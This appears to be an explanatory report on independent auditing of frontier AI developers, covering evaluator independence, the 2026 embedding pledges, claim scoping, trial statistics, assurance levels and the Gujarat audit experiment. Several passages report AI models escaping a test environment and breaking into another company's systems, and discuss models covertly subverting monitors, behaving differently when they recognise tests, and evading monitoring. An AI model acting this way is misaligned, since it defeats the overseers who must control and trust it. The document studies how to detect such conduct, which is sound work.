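# Independent Auditing of AI Systems: Independence, Transparency, Several Auditors and Repeated Evaluation

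## What an independent audit of an AI system is

An independent audit of an AI system is a structured examination of the system, or of its developer, by a party that the developer does not own, govern or direct. The auditors compare their findings with stated claims or criteria and report a conclusion. Accountants do this for company accounts, and testing laboratories do it for electrical goods. The practice is new in AI, and most of the current debate is about "frontier" developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose models.

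*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a demanding definition, in which auditors verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep, secure access to non-public information.

### Audits, tests and certificates

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot will not help anyone build a biological weapon. Several kinds of examination bear on that claim.

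- A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. It yields a number, such as the share of dangerous requests that the model refused.
- Red-teaming is an attack by people (or other AI systems) who try to get past the refusals. One success refutes the claim. A week of failures is weaker evidence, since the next attacker may be better.
- An internal review is the developer's own staff going over the same ground.
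- An audit starts from the claim and works back to the evidence that would confirm or refute it. The auditors may run a benchmark and hire a red team. They may also check that the version they tested is the one customers use, and find out who inside the company can switch the safeguard off.
- Certification is a formal statement that a system or organisation meets a standard. It usually rests on an audit, and it requires a standard to certify against.

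Most AI researchers use "evaluation" to mean a test or set of tests of what a model can do or tends to do. An audit uses evaluations as one kind of evidence.

Auditors in other industries also classify audits by who carries them out. In a first-party audit, the developer examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer examines a supplier, as a bank might before it buys an AI service. In a third-party audit, the examiner is neither the supplier nor a customer. An independent audit must be a third-party audit, but a third party can still lack independence if it relies on the developer for income.

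Audits also differ in what they examine. An audit of a model looks only at the trained network, often at a single checkpoint (a version saved at one point during training). An audit of a deployed product also covers the model's filters and instructions, the tools it can operate and the people who use it. An audit of an organisation covers how the company protects its models from theft, how it uses them internally and who decides that a release is safe.

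Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit should take the whole organisation as its unit. They warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one component in isolation and treats the result as if it applied to the whole. A test of the public product, for example, would miss harm done inside the company by a model that never reaches customers. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they covertly work against their developers, similarly points out that much of the risk comes from the procedures around a model, such as when the company's monitoring does not cover every place where the model runs.

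Brundage and colleagues write that an audit of a company that only builds on someone else's model would not be fully credible unless somebody had also audited that model.

### Why the developer cannot certify itself

A developer knows more about its system than anyone else. It holds the training records and incident logs, and it knows which tests went badly. Outsiders who rely on published material often cannot tell what conditions a test ran under, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

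The developer also gains from a favourable verdict. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their checks or sign off early so that a product launches on time.

Together these two facts give outsiders little reason to trust a developer's claims, even when they are true. A careless competitor can publish the same assurances at lower cost. Buyers who cannot tell the two companies apart have no reason to pay for the extra care, so the careful company cannot recover what it spent. Economists call this adverse selection. An auditor with inside access and no stake in the result can show buyers which company is more careful.

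A company's self-assessment can miss problems even when everyone involved is honest. Close-knit teams talk themselves out of their doubts, and the staff of one company may lack the expertise to foresee every way outsiders could misuse its model. Self-assessment is still valuable because insiders already have the material they need and can act on problems quickly. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), a chapter of a report by the US government's telecommunications and information agency, describes both internal and independent assessments as important and notes that internal assessments are often the starting point for independent ones.

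There is some direct evidence that outside testers find safety problems. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that found safety issues, which developers then fixed before release. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the exercise exposed several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

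These cases are good evidence that outside review helps, but weaker evidence that auditing would make the industry safer overall, because the companies volunteered and developers have had a large say in the timing, scope and publication of such work. Many of Brundage's co-authors also work for organisations, including METR and Apollo, that carry out or promote such assessments, so they have an interest in the conclusion.

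Two common alternatives to independent auditing are for developers to publish everything and for government inspectors to do the job. Against the first, Brundage and colleagues argue that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and that most readers could not interpret them. Against the second, they argue that governments may lack the technical expertise, capacity and agility to do it alone. This supports using private auditors alongside the state, which would still have a substantial role.

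### What an audit cannot do

An audit does not make a system safe, because auditors only find and report problems. The developer has to fix them, and somebody needs the power to insist if it refuses. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, writes in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in actual decisions about development.

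An audit also cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. In NTIA's example, how to test for discrimination and with what data are technical questions, but what counts as problematic discrimination is a normative question that must be answered using the law and norms of housing, employment or finance. Similarly, if a model gives a would-be attacker slightly more help than a search engine does, an auditor can estimate how much more, but someone with the authority to impose that risk on other people has to decide whether to release the model.

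An audit's factual findings also have limits. Failing to find a dangerous ability does not prove that the model lacks it. Brundage and colleagues think a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as the developer changes the model or the software around it. Auditors also usually have to take some of what the company tells them on trust. The same paper describes four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit justifies. Auditors can rule out material deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible.

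A poor system of audits could be worse than useless. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed arrangements could neglect the harms that most affect people, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". For example, a reassuring report on the wrong question would protect the company more than the people its system affects.

### From bias audits to the pledges of September 2026

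Early AI audits were mostly bias audits, in which auditors checked whether a tool treated some groups of people worse than others. The tool usually had one job, such as ranking job applicants. General-purpose models are harder to audit because one model may write software, give medical advice and operate a computer.

OpenAI has supported outside pre-release tests of early model checkpoints since it launched GPT-4 in 2023. Charnock and colleagues note that most such tests ran through an API, an interface that lets a program send requests to a model and receive its answers. API access lets outsiders question the model but not examine the company. By December 2025, some testers had begun writing terms for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators that the nonprofit Transluce founded and chairs, issued a standard and checklist called AEF-1, which Transluce's *Governance*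 page lists among its projects.

Two events in the summer of 2026 raised demand for independent audits. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to help gain time to address emerging risks and strengthen oversight (Pielemeier, 2026, *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*). It was then disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

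Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave that incident as one of two reasons for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The other was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. As a first step, he proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei, who heads Anthropic, committed Anthropic to this whether or not others followed, and called on governments to require the other companies to do the same. He cited as a precedent the supervisors who work alongside banks' own staff.

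The essay appeared on 12 September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day to do likewise, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support but made no promise. Even the firm pledges left the terms open. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations and presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments. Mowshowitz judged that the agreements fell short of what Altman had promised.

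Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Trump administration officials saw the push for oversight as an attempt by leading companies to shape regulation in their own favour. Sceptics in the industry also objected to METR, which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The debate therefore moved quickly from whether to allow auditors to which auditors to allow and on what terms.

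### The AI Evaluator Forum's letter

The Forum published its answer on 18 September. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter about embedded evaluators, meaning independent auditors whose staff work inside the developer with access resembling an employee's. It appeared with more than 100 signatures, a number that later passed 200. The signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. They call on all frontier companies to embed evaluators, and they set five minimum conditions:

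1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control, meaning the power to decide what their report contains and whether it appears. They disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. At a minimum, no frontier company owns or governs them or does other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. **Differing viewpoints and expertise.** Companies embed several evaluation organisations across the main areas of risk. They allow and encourage these evaluators to share where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's employees.
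3. **Transparency.** Evaluators disclose their methods and findings, the access they had and the terms they worked under. Companies keep non-disclosure agreements narrow and let evaluators speak directly to the board. Companies may redact (remove material before publication) only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety.
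4. **Protection from retaliation.** A company does not punish evaluators for unflattering results. This covers lawsuits, and it covers money: evaluators need confidence that their funding will survive a bad report.
5. **Access.** Evaluators get the same relevant systems, data, tools and rooms as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, and can talk to staff one to one. There are exceptions for data belonging to customers and other third parties.

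The signatories call the list incomplete. They also describe embedded evaluation as a complement to wider public transparency and to access for other researchers.

The first condition allows a developer to pay its auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, which is why the fourth condition has to deal with funding again. The first condition also has no specific rule about past employment or shared donors, and Bak-Coleman (2026) criticises it for this in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*. He argues that many of the Forum's twelve member organisations belong to one small community, which grew on money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. One of his examples is the head of the nonprofit Guidelight, who used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

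An evaluator could pass all of the letter's specific tests and still share its funders and former colleagues with everyone else in the field. Dealing with ties like these therefore depends heavily on how evaluators apply the phrase "disclose and mitigate". The ties do not show that any particular report is biased.

### Four principles

Much of what these groups ask for falls under four principles.

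- **Independence**: the auditor's conclusions, and its survival as an organisation, do not depend on the developer's approval.
- **Transparency**: people outside can learn what the auditors examined, how, on what terms and with what result.
- **Pluralism**: several auditors with different expertise, methods and viewpoints examine a developer.
- **Iterative evaluation**: auditors repeat or update their work as the system, its use and the available tests change.

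The grouping sorts lists that only partly overlap. The Forum has five conditions, OpenAI published seven principles and Brundage and colleagues propose eight.

The Forum's letter includes the first three principles, each as a numbered condition. Its other two conditions are protection from retaliation, which belongs with independence, and access, which auditors need before any of the four principles can do much good. None of the five conditions requires iterative evaluation. Having staff on site suggests a continuing presence, but a company could satisfy all five by hosting several evaluators once, for a month.

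OpenAI published its document four days after the letter. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the document treats independence as access that lets assessors challenge the company's assumptions and reach their own conclusions. The document qualifies transparency by giving developers time to fix problems before publication and letting them request redactions. For pluralism, OpenAI expects several assessors to take different parts of the work according to their expertise. That brings in more knowledge, but assessors who never examine the same thing have little occasion to contradict one another, and the Forum's signatories want such disagreements in the open. On iteration, the document covers training, evaluation, internal use and release, so assessors would scrutinize a model at more than one stage.

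Apollo Research's principles, published on 30 September, cover a narrower subject, the risk that models secretly subvert their developers. They centre on verifying or falsifying a developer's safety claims and reporting the results publicly, so transparency is part of the design. To protect independence, Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Apollo also supports iterative evaluation by arguing against testing only the final checkpoint, since problems can arise and do damage long before a model is finished.

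The demand for repeated evaluation is most explicit in the research papers. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to come with the assumptions it rests on, and to expire automatically when one of them stops being true.

Pluralism can also extend beyond technical specialists. Pielemeier, who directs the Global Network Initiative, compared the Forum's letter with three others from 2026 and found that relatively few people had signed more than one. His organisation helped produce one of them, a human-rights letter with 84 signatories, mainly from the global majority (the countries outside the West where most people live). Its signatories argue that assessments work better when civil society and academics help write the framework alongside companies and engineers. On that view, a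 fifth or sixth evaluator from the same professional circle would add little.

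## Setting the scope and the claims to be tested

An auditor cannot answer the question "Is this system safe?" because it doesn't specify which version of the system is meant, who uses it or for what. Auditors therefore start by replacing it with narrower claims that evidence could confirm or refute. Developers' own statements are often just as vague. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built, and that such a claim is only as sound as the test behind it.

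The essay *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* has a good example of why this matters. A charity lets an AI agent read donor records and send emails, and instructs it not to disclose confidential information. The charity runs 10,000 tests and the agent never leaks anything. Four different claims might follow:

- Nobody saw a leak in those 10,000 tests.
- The agent passed the test suite.
- The agent will not leak donor information in real use.
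- The agent cannot leak donor information.

The tests show only how the agent behaved in the tested cases. To predict its behaviour in real use, the charity also needs evidence that the tests resemble that use. To show that a leak is impossible, it needs something other than tests, such as a database permission that stops the agent from reading the records.

The essay asks that every safety claim specify the system, its intended use, the threat model (who or what might cause harm, and how) and the assumptions behind the claim. "Our chatbot is safe" might become a claim that a red team could quickly refute if it were false, such as "the version that customers use today, with its filters on, does not give working instructions for a nerve agent to an untrained user who tries for a day".

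### From a developer's claim to a published result

Apollo Research built its design for embedded evaluations around claims like this, which the developer has to state first. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) asks whether models ever try to subvert the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors. It lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely:

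1. Training did not give the model an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company used it internally.
4. The company would detect subversive reasoning.

Before testing begins, the auditors state what would confirm or refute each claim, which makes it harder for either side to explain away an awkward result. A training task that rewarded a model for disabling its monitor would count heavily against the claim about training. One logged attempt at subversion would refute the claim about internal use. An empty log would support that claim only if the logging covered every place where the model ran and the monitors could recognise an attempt. Auditors could check the second condition by planting examples of subversive reasoning and counting how many the monitors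 flag.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that their access in the first stage will include selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of interventions in training, the monitoring systems and the behaviour those systems flagged. OpenAI will also provide researchers who can explain the context.

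Apollo plans to publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Each will give its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. If the reports left those questions out, readers could easily assume that Apollo had examined them and found no problems.

The wording of the claims changed slightly before the pilot. OpenAI's claim about testing is that strong evaluations and red-teaming "do not elicit subversion", which describes the outcome of some tests rather than the model's propensity for subversion. The claim that the company would detect subversive reasoning became a claim that such reasoning would be "detectable", which could be true even if nobody were looking for it. Apollo's announcement also uses the softer wording. A favourable report on these claims would support a weaker conclusion than one on the original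 claims.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

When a claim is about a rate, auditors can use simple statistics to work out how much testing it needs. Suppose a developer claims that a safeguard fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 attempts to get past it, and the auditors make 300 attempts that all fail.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditors can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. A rate of 0.5%, fifty times what the developer claims, would still produce 300 clean trials 22% of the time.

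Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for a small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean tests. The charity's 10,000 clean tests would give a bound of only about 1 in 3,300.

A single failure raises the number of trials required to about 47,000. Even a safeguard that is ten times better than claimed has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

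The calculation makes several assumptions:

- The trials are representative of the attempts that the claim is about. A filter might stop 30,000 typical requests and still have one hole that a determined attacker finds and then uses every time.
- The trials are independent. If the auditors repeat 300 prompts 100 times each, they have 30,000 trials, but their evidence about new prompts may be closer to that from 300.
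- The auditors recognise every failure. If their scoring misses half of them, they need about 60,000 clean trials.
- The safeguard stays the same throughout, and the auditors report every trial. A developer that patches each hole and restarts the count is testing a different safeguard each time.
- The system behaves in tests as it does in use, which is doubtful for models that can recognise a test, as Apollo Research (2026) warns.

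Automated attacks make it practical to run 30,000 trials. If each trial took a human expert an hour, 30,000 trials would take one person about 15 years of work. For claims about skilled human attackers, auditors will usually have to rely on fewer but serious attempts and on examining how the safeguard works. That can be good evidence, but it will not justify a figure like 1 in 10,000.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulation should require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. These assumptions include that the developer has considered all the relevant threats, that the test task is a valid stand-in for the real danger, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. They think developers cannot currently justify many of these well. An auditor can treat each assumption as a further claim to test.

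### Why the audit covers the whole company

Even a safeguard that passed 30,000 trials would be one part of one product. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour by the AI system; theft of models or data, and tampering with them; and social effects such as addiction to AI or the facilitation of self-harm. The abstraction errors they warn of, in which a correct finding about one part misleads people about the whole, take four forms:

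- Auditors may examine the best-behaved system. Developers also have internal research models, versions built for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product.
- The settings around an unchanged model may change. A developer might connect a new tool or relax a filter after the audit.
- Safe components may combine into an unsafe system. A model that refuses harmful requests in a single chat might still contribute to harm when software chains many of its actions together.
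- The company may protect its public interface well and its trade secrets badly. Someone who steals a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) can run it without any of the company's filters.

To avoid these errors, lead auditors would look at models and the systems around them, computing hardware, and governance. Hardware records matter because a gap in a company's account of its computing power could point to a training run the auditors don't know about. Examining governance, meaning who makes decisions and what incentives they face, helps auditors judge how far to trust the documents they receive.

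The AI Evaluator Forum also takes a broad view. In its letter, it asks evaluators to assess AI systems, significant incidents of real-world harm, and companies' training, deployment, oversight and safeguard practices. Charnock and colleagues propose a narrower minimum for embedded assessments, centred on the risks of using AI inside the company. This minimum covers how the company monitors its AI agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and how well aligned the models are.

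A small team that tries to audit a whole company may learn little about any part of it. Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits may focus on particular areas, provided that the auditors relate their conclusions to the whole company and that other audits cover the rest.

### Four levels of assurance

The paper's four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) measure confidence in an audit's conclusion, not the company's safety, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

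| Level | Time | Typical access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access (inputs and outputs only) to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents; key staff | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial ("gray-box") access to internal workings; samples of training data and logs; records of decisions and past incidents; staff from several teams | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
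| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access (full view of internal workings) to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware supply chains | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; several independently selected teams with full access; short-notice inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

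The levels also differ in what the auditors can conclude. After three weeks at AAL-1, they might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, they might add that they reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. An AAL-3 team could report that no undisclosed training run exceeded an agreed size. AAL-4 is meant for conclusions that must hold even if the company is trying to cheat, such as those used to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

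Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They concede that some other fields would not call an AAL-1 exercise an audit. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of that year. They thought AAL-3 might be achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. Their cost figures are rough estimates.

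Apollo's pilot at OpenAI resembles AAL-2 in length and in much of its access. But it covers only one kind of risk, so even a very thorough report would not give moderate assurance about OpenAI as a whole.

Time and access account for much of the difference between the levels, and the pledges of September 2026 were mainly pledges of access. *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published later that month by the think tank Brookings, argued that access is not enough and asked how to ensure that the results are useful. Being able to read every monitoring log at a company does not by itself support a claim about the company's models. The evaluator still has to decide what log entry would contradict the claim, search for it, and check whether any logs are missing. Until then, the evaluator's presence at the company may reassure the public without giving it more reason for confidence.

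### A verdict or a reasoned opinion

A laboratory can pass or fail an electric kettle because a standard sets out the tests and what counts as a failure. Buyers can use the verdict to compare products without reading a technical report, and a regulator can ban whatever fails.

But a buyer cannot learn from a bare pass how narrowly the product passed or what the laboratory left untested. A pass also gives the developer a target. In *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser et al. (2026) argue that metrics are always partial and contestable, and they apply Goodhart's law to AI: people start to optimise for the metric and lose sight of the objective it was supposed to track. For instance, a developer could train a model to refuse every request in a known test, yet leave it just as helpful to an attacker who rewords the requests.

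A reasoned opinion gives the conclusion and the argument for it. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. A reader can then see how confident the auditors are in each claim. But someone has to read and understand the report, and a company can quote only its most favourable sentence.

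There are few agreed criteria for auditing AI. Auditors can still verify factual claims, such as whether a company ran the tests it described before release, because this requires no outside standard. But to judge whether those tests were good enough, they need some view of what counts as enough.

One fallback is to audit against the developer's own safety policy, which Brundage and colleagues list as a possible standard alongside regulation and industry best practice. Using it alone would reward companies for promising little, since they could pass easily while a more careful competitor failed to meet its own, much stricter policy.

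Brundage and colleagues would let auditors define metrics and criteria instead of only validating the company's choices. This weakens the developer's control, but if every auditor uses different criteria, buyers still cannot compare companies, and an adverse finding is easier to dismiss as one auditor's opinion. For now, a reasoned opinion is the better default, with pass-or-fail verdicts for narrow matters where a threshold already exists. In either case, auditors should settle the criteria before they see the results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, likewise covers defining objectives right after its introduction.

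### How scoping goes wrong

A developer that controls which questions an audit covers can get a favourable report even from an honest auditor. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, point out that the companies that make and sell AI also play a key role in designing and promoting evaluations. The results serve both as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation.

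Developers have legitimate reasons to set some limits on audits, which take up staff time and expose secrets. OpenAI's agreement with METR is a compromise that confines the first assessment to OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) to date, but lets METR set its own priorities within that run and the agreed access. METR can therefore investigate a surprising finding within the run, but it would need a new agreement to pursue one beyond it.

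The Forum's condition on retaliation also protects an evaluator's choice of reasonable methods, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge. It would help if reports listed any claims that the developer refused to let auditors test.

An audit's scope can leave out whole categories of risk even when nobody intends to mislead. OpenAI says its initial assessments focus on alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. This is a reasonable place to start after models escaped a test environment in the summer, but it puts less weight on harms to ordinary users, such as addiction or encouragement to self-harm. Claim-based audits are especially prone to such gaps because they test only the claims that have been made. Auditors can reduce the problem by starting from a list of possible harms and asking the developer for a claim about each.

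Even with a well-chosen scope, people may report a narrow result as a broad one. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from the university's institute for human-centred AI, suggests three questions: what is someone claiming, what did they test, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim? Suppose the developer in the earlier example announces that "independent auditors found our chatbot safe". The auditors tested only one safeguard with 30,000 automated requests, so they have no evidence about skilled human attackers, the company's other models or what happens when the chatbot can operate other software. An accurate announcement would give the safeguard's version, the kind of requests, the number of trials and the upper bound on the failure rate.

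## Choosing and paying the auditor

AI developers usually choose the auditors who test their claims, and often pay them. Even an auditor that no AI company owns may therefore need a company's goodwill.

### Six ways to depend on a developer

Auditing involves many judgement calls. The auditors must decide how many days to spend attacking a safeguard before they stop, and whether a half-useful answer about a toxin counts as a failure. They can make every one of these calls sincerely and still lean the same way each time. Six kinds of dependence can cause this:

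- **Ownership.** A developer that owns part of an auditor, or sits on its board, can influence whom the auditor hires and what it studies without ever commenting on a report. Auditors who hold shares in the developer lose money if their own report frightens investors.
- **Money.** An auditor that gets much of its income from one client has to think about next year's contract. Income can also come in kind. METR acknowledged in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role* that AI companies had given it compute credits (free use of computing power) for its research.
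- **Staff.** People who used to work for the developer know where to look, but they may also accept explanations that they once gave themselves. People who hope to work there have a reason to be agreeable.
- **Selection.** A developer that picks its own auditor can pick one whose methods are gentle.
- **Continued access.** Auditors who want the developer to let them back in have a reason not to embarrass it, even if they take none of its money.
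- **Editorial control.** If the developer has a say over the text, auditors may leave out a tentative but worrying finding to avoid an argument.

A developer's choice of auditor can bias a report even when the auditor is completely impartial. Suppose ten honest auditors estimate the same risk, and their estimates follow a bell curve centered on the true value. The lowest estimate will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too low. A developer that can guess which auditor would produce it can hire that auditor and get a report that understates the risk. With only three auditors, the lowest estimate will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations too low, so a developer gains less by shopping around in a small market.

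In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their experiment tested whether different incentives could still make auditors more truthful.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the system the researchers studied, each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's water and smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

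Under strict formal rules, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence over a false report. Yet auditors and people at the plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At such low prices, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

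Working with the regulator, the researchers enrolled all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Gujarat's two largest cities. They left 240 plants under the old system as a control group. For the other 233, they changed four things:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool of research money paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
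3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, at the same places and by the same methods. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen but not when.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

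Late in the second year, the colleges also made unannounced back-checks at control plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions under both systems. The table gives the share of readings for suspended particles in smoke that fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | In auditors' reports | In back-checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control plants (old system) | 73% | 19% |
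| Treatment plants (new system) | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particle limit, but the back-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded it. The auditors mostly avoided suspiciously low readings by reporting plants as just under the limit.

Across all pollutants, about 56% of readings at control plants were truly within the limits, and auditors falsely reported another 29% as compliant. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, but some remained, as the gap between 39% and 14% in the table shows.

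Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at the plants under the new one. Their staff and training were the same under both systems and only their incentives changed, so the difference is unlikely to be explained by more honest auditors signing up for the new scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the treatment group were also polluting less than those in the control group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

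The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This fits how the regulator behaved. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a reading was less than one and a half times the limit. The estimate also depends partly on a few very dirty control plants. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

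Because every treatment plant got all four changes, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the changes depended on each other. Back-checks do little if an auditor still wants a reputation for leniency, higher fees do little if nobody checks the work, and a lottery does little if the fee is too low to pay for real measurements.

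They estimate, tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300.

The regulator later adopted much of the design. 3ie (2019), an organisation that had funded the study, reports that in 2012 the regulator's leadership approved random allocation, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors, and introduced them in January 2015. Software now makes the assignments, so neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits whom. According to J-PAL, the plants themselves pay a fixed cost for the audit. In the experiment, the money came from outside the plants, so the measured effects may not apply exactly to the current system.

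### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat study is unusually strong evidence because the researchers randomised the plants and could check the auditors' numbers against independent measurements. Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors, but they believe every third-party audit market has the same underlying conflict of interest. The study's most transferable lesson is that auditors report differently when the audited company cannot replace them.

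Copying the lottery would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and they could all do the same job. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members with different specialities, so a lottery might send experts on biological weapons to look for models that subvert their training. A lottery within one speciality might have only two or three candidates. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in fields where they need similar time to start, for example to learn a company's books.

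Back-checks are harder to apply to AI models than they were in Gujarat, where a second team could sample the same chimney ten days later with the same technology. Two competent teams that test a model for dangerous abilities may disagree because one is better at drawing those abilities out, or because the developer changed the model between tests. If auditors' pay depended on matching a second team's results, they would also have a reason to copy that team's methods, including any mistakes.

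Back-checks could still work for narrower tasks. A second team could rerun a test on a stored copy of the same model, rescore a random sample of transcripts, or plant a few suspicious records in a monitoring log and see whether the first team found them.

AI evaluators may also be more honest to begin with than Gujarat's auditors were. They are few and well known, their reports get close attention, and a careless report could badly damage their reputations. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, but they add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have failed to keep reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

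### Who could choose and who could pay

The simplest arrangement is for the developer to pick and pay its own auditor. This needs no new law or institution, and the developer can choose people who already understand its systems. But it also recreates the incentives of the old Gujarat system.

Credit ratings provide further evidence of the danger. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated, and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

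Paying the auditor in advance helps a little, because the developer can't withhold the fee until it sees the result. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the credit rating agencies on upfront payment. A long contract that the developer cannot cancel would help more. Neither measure stops a developer from choosing a lenient auditor in the first place.

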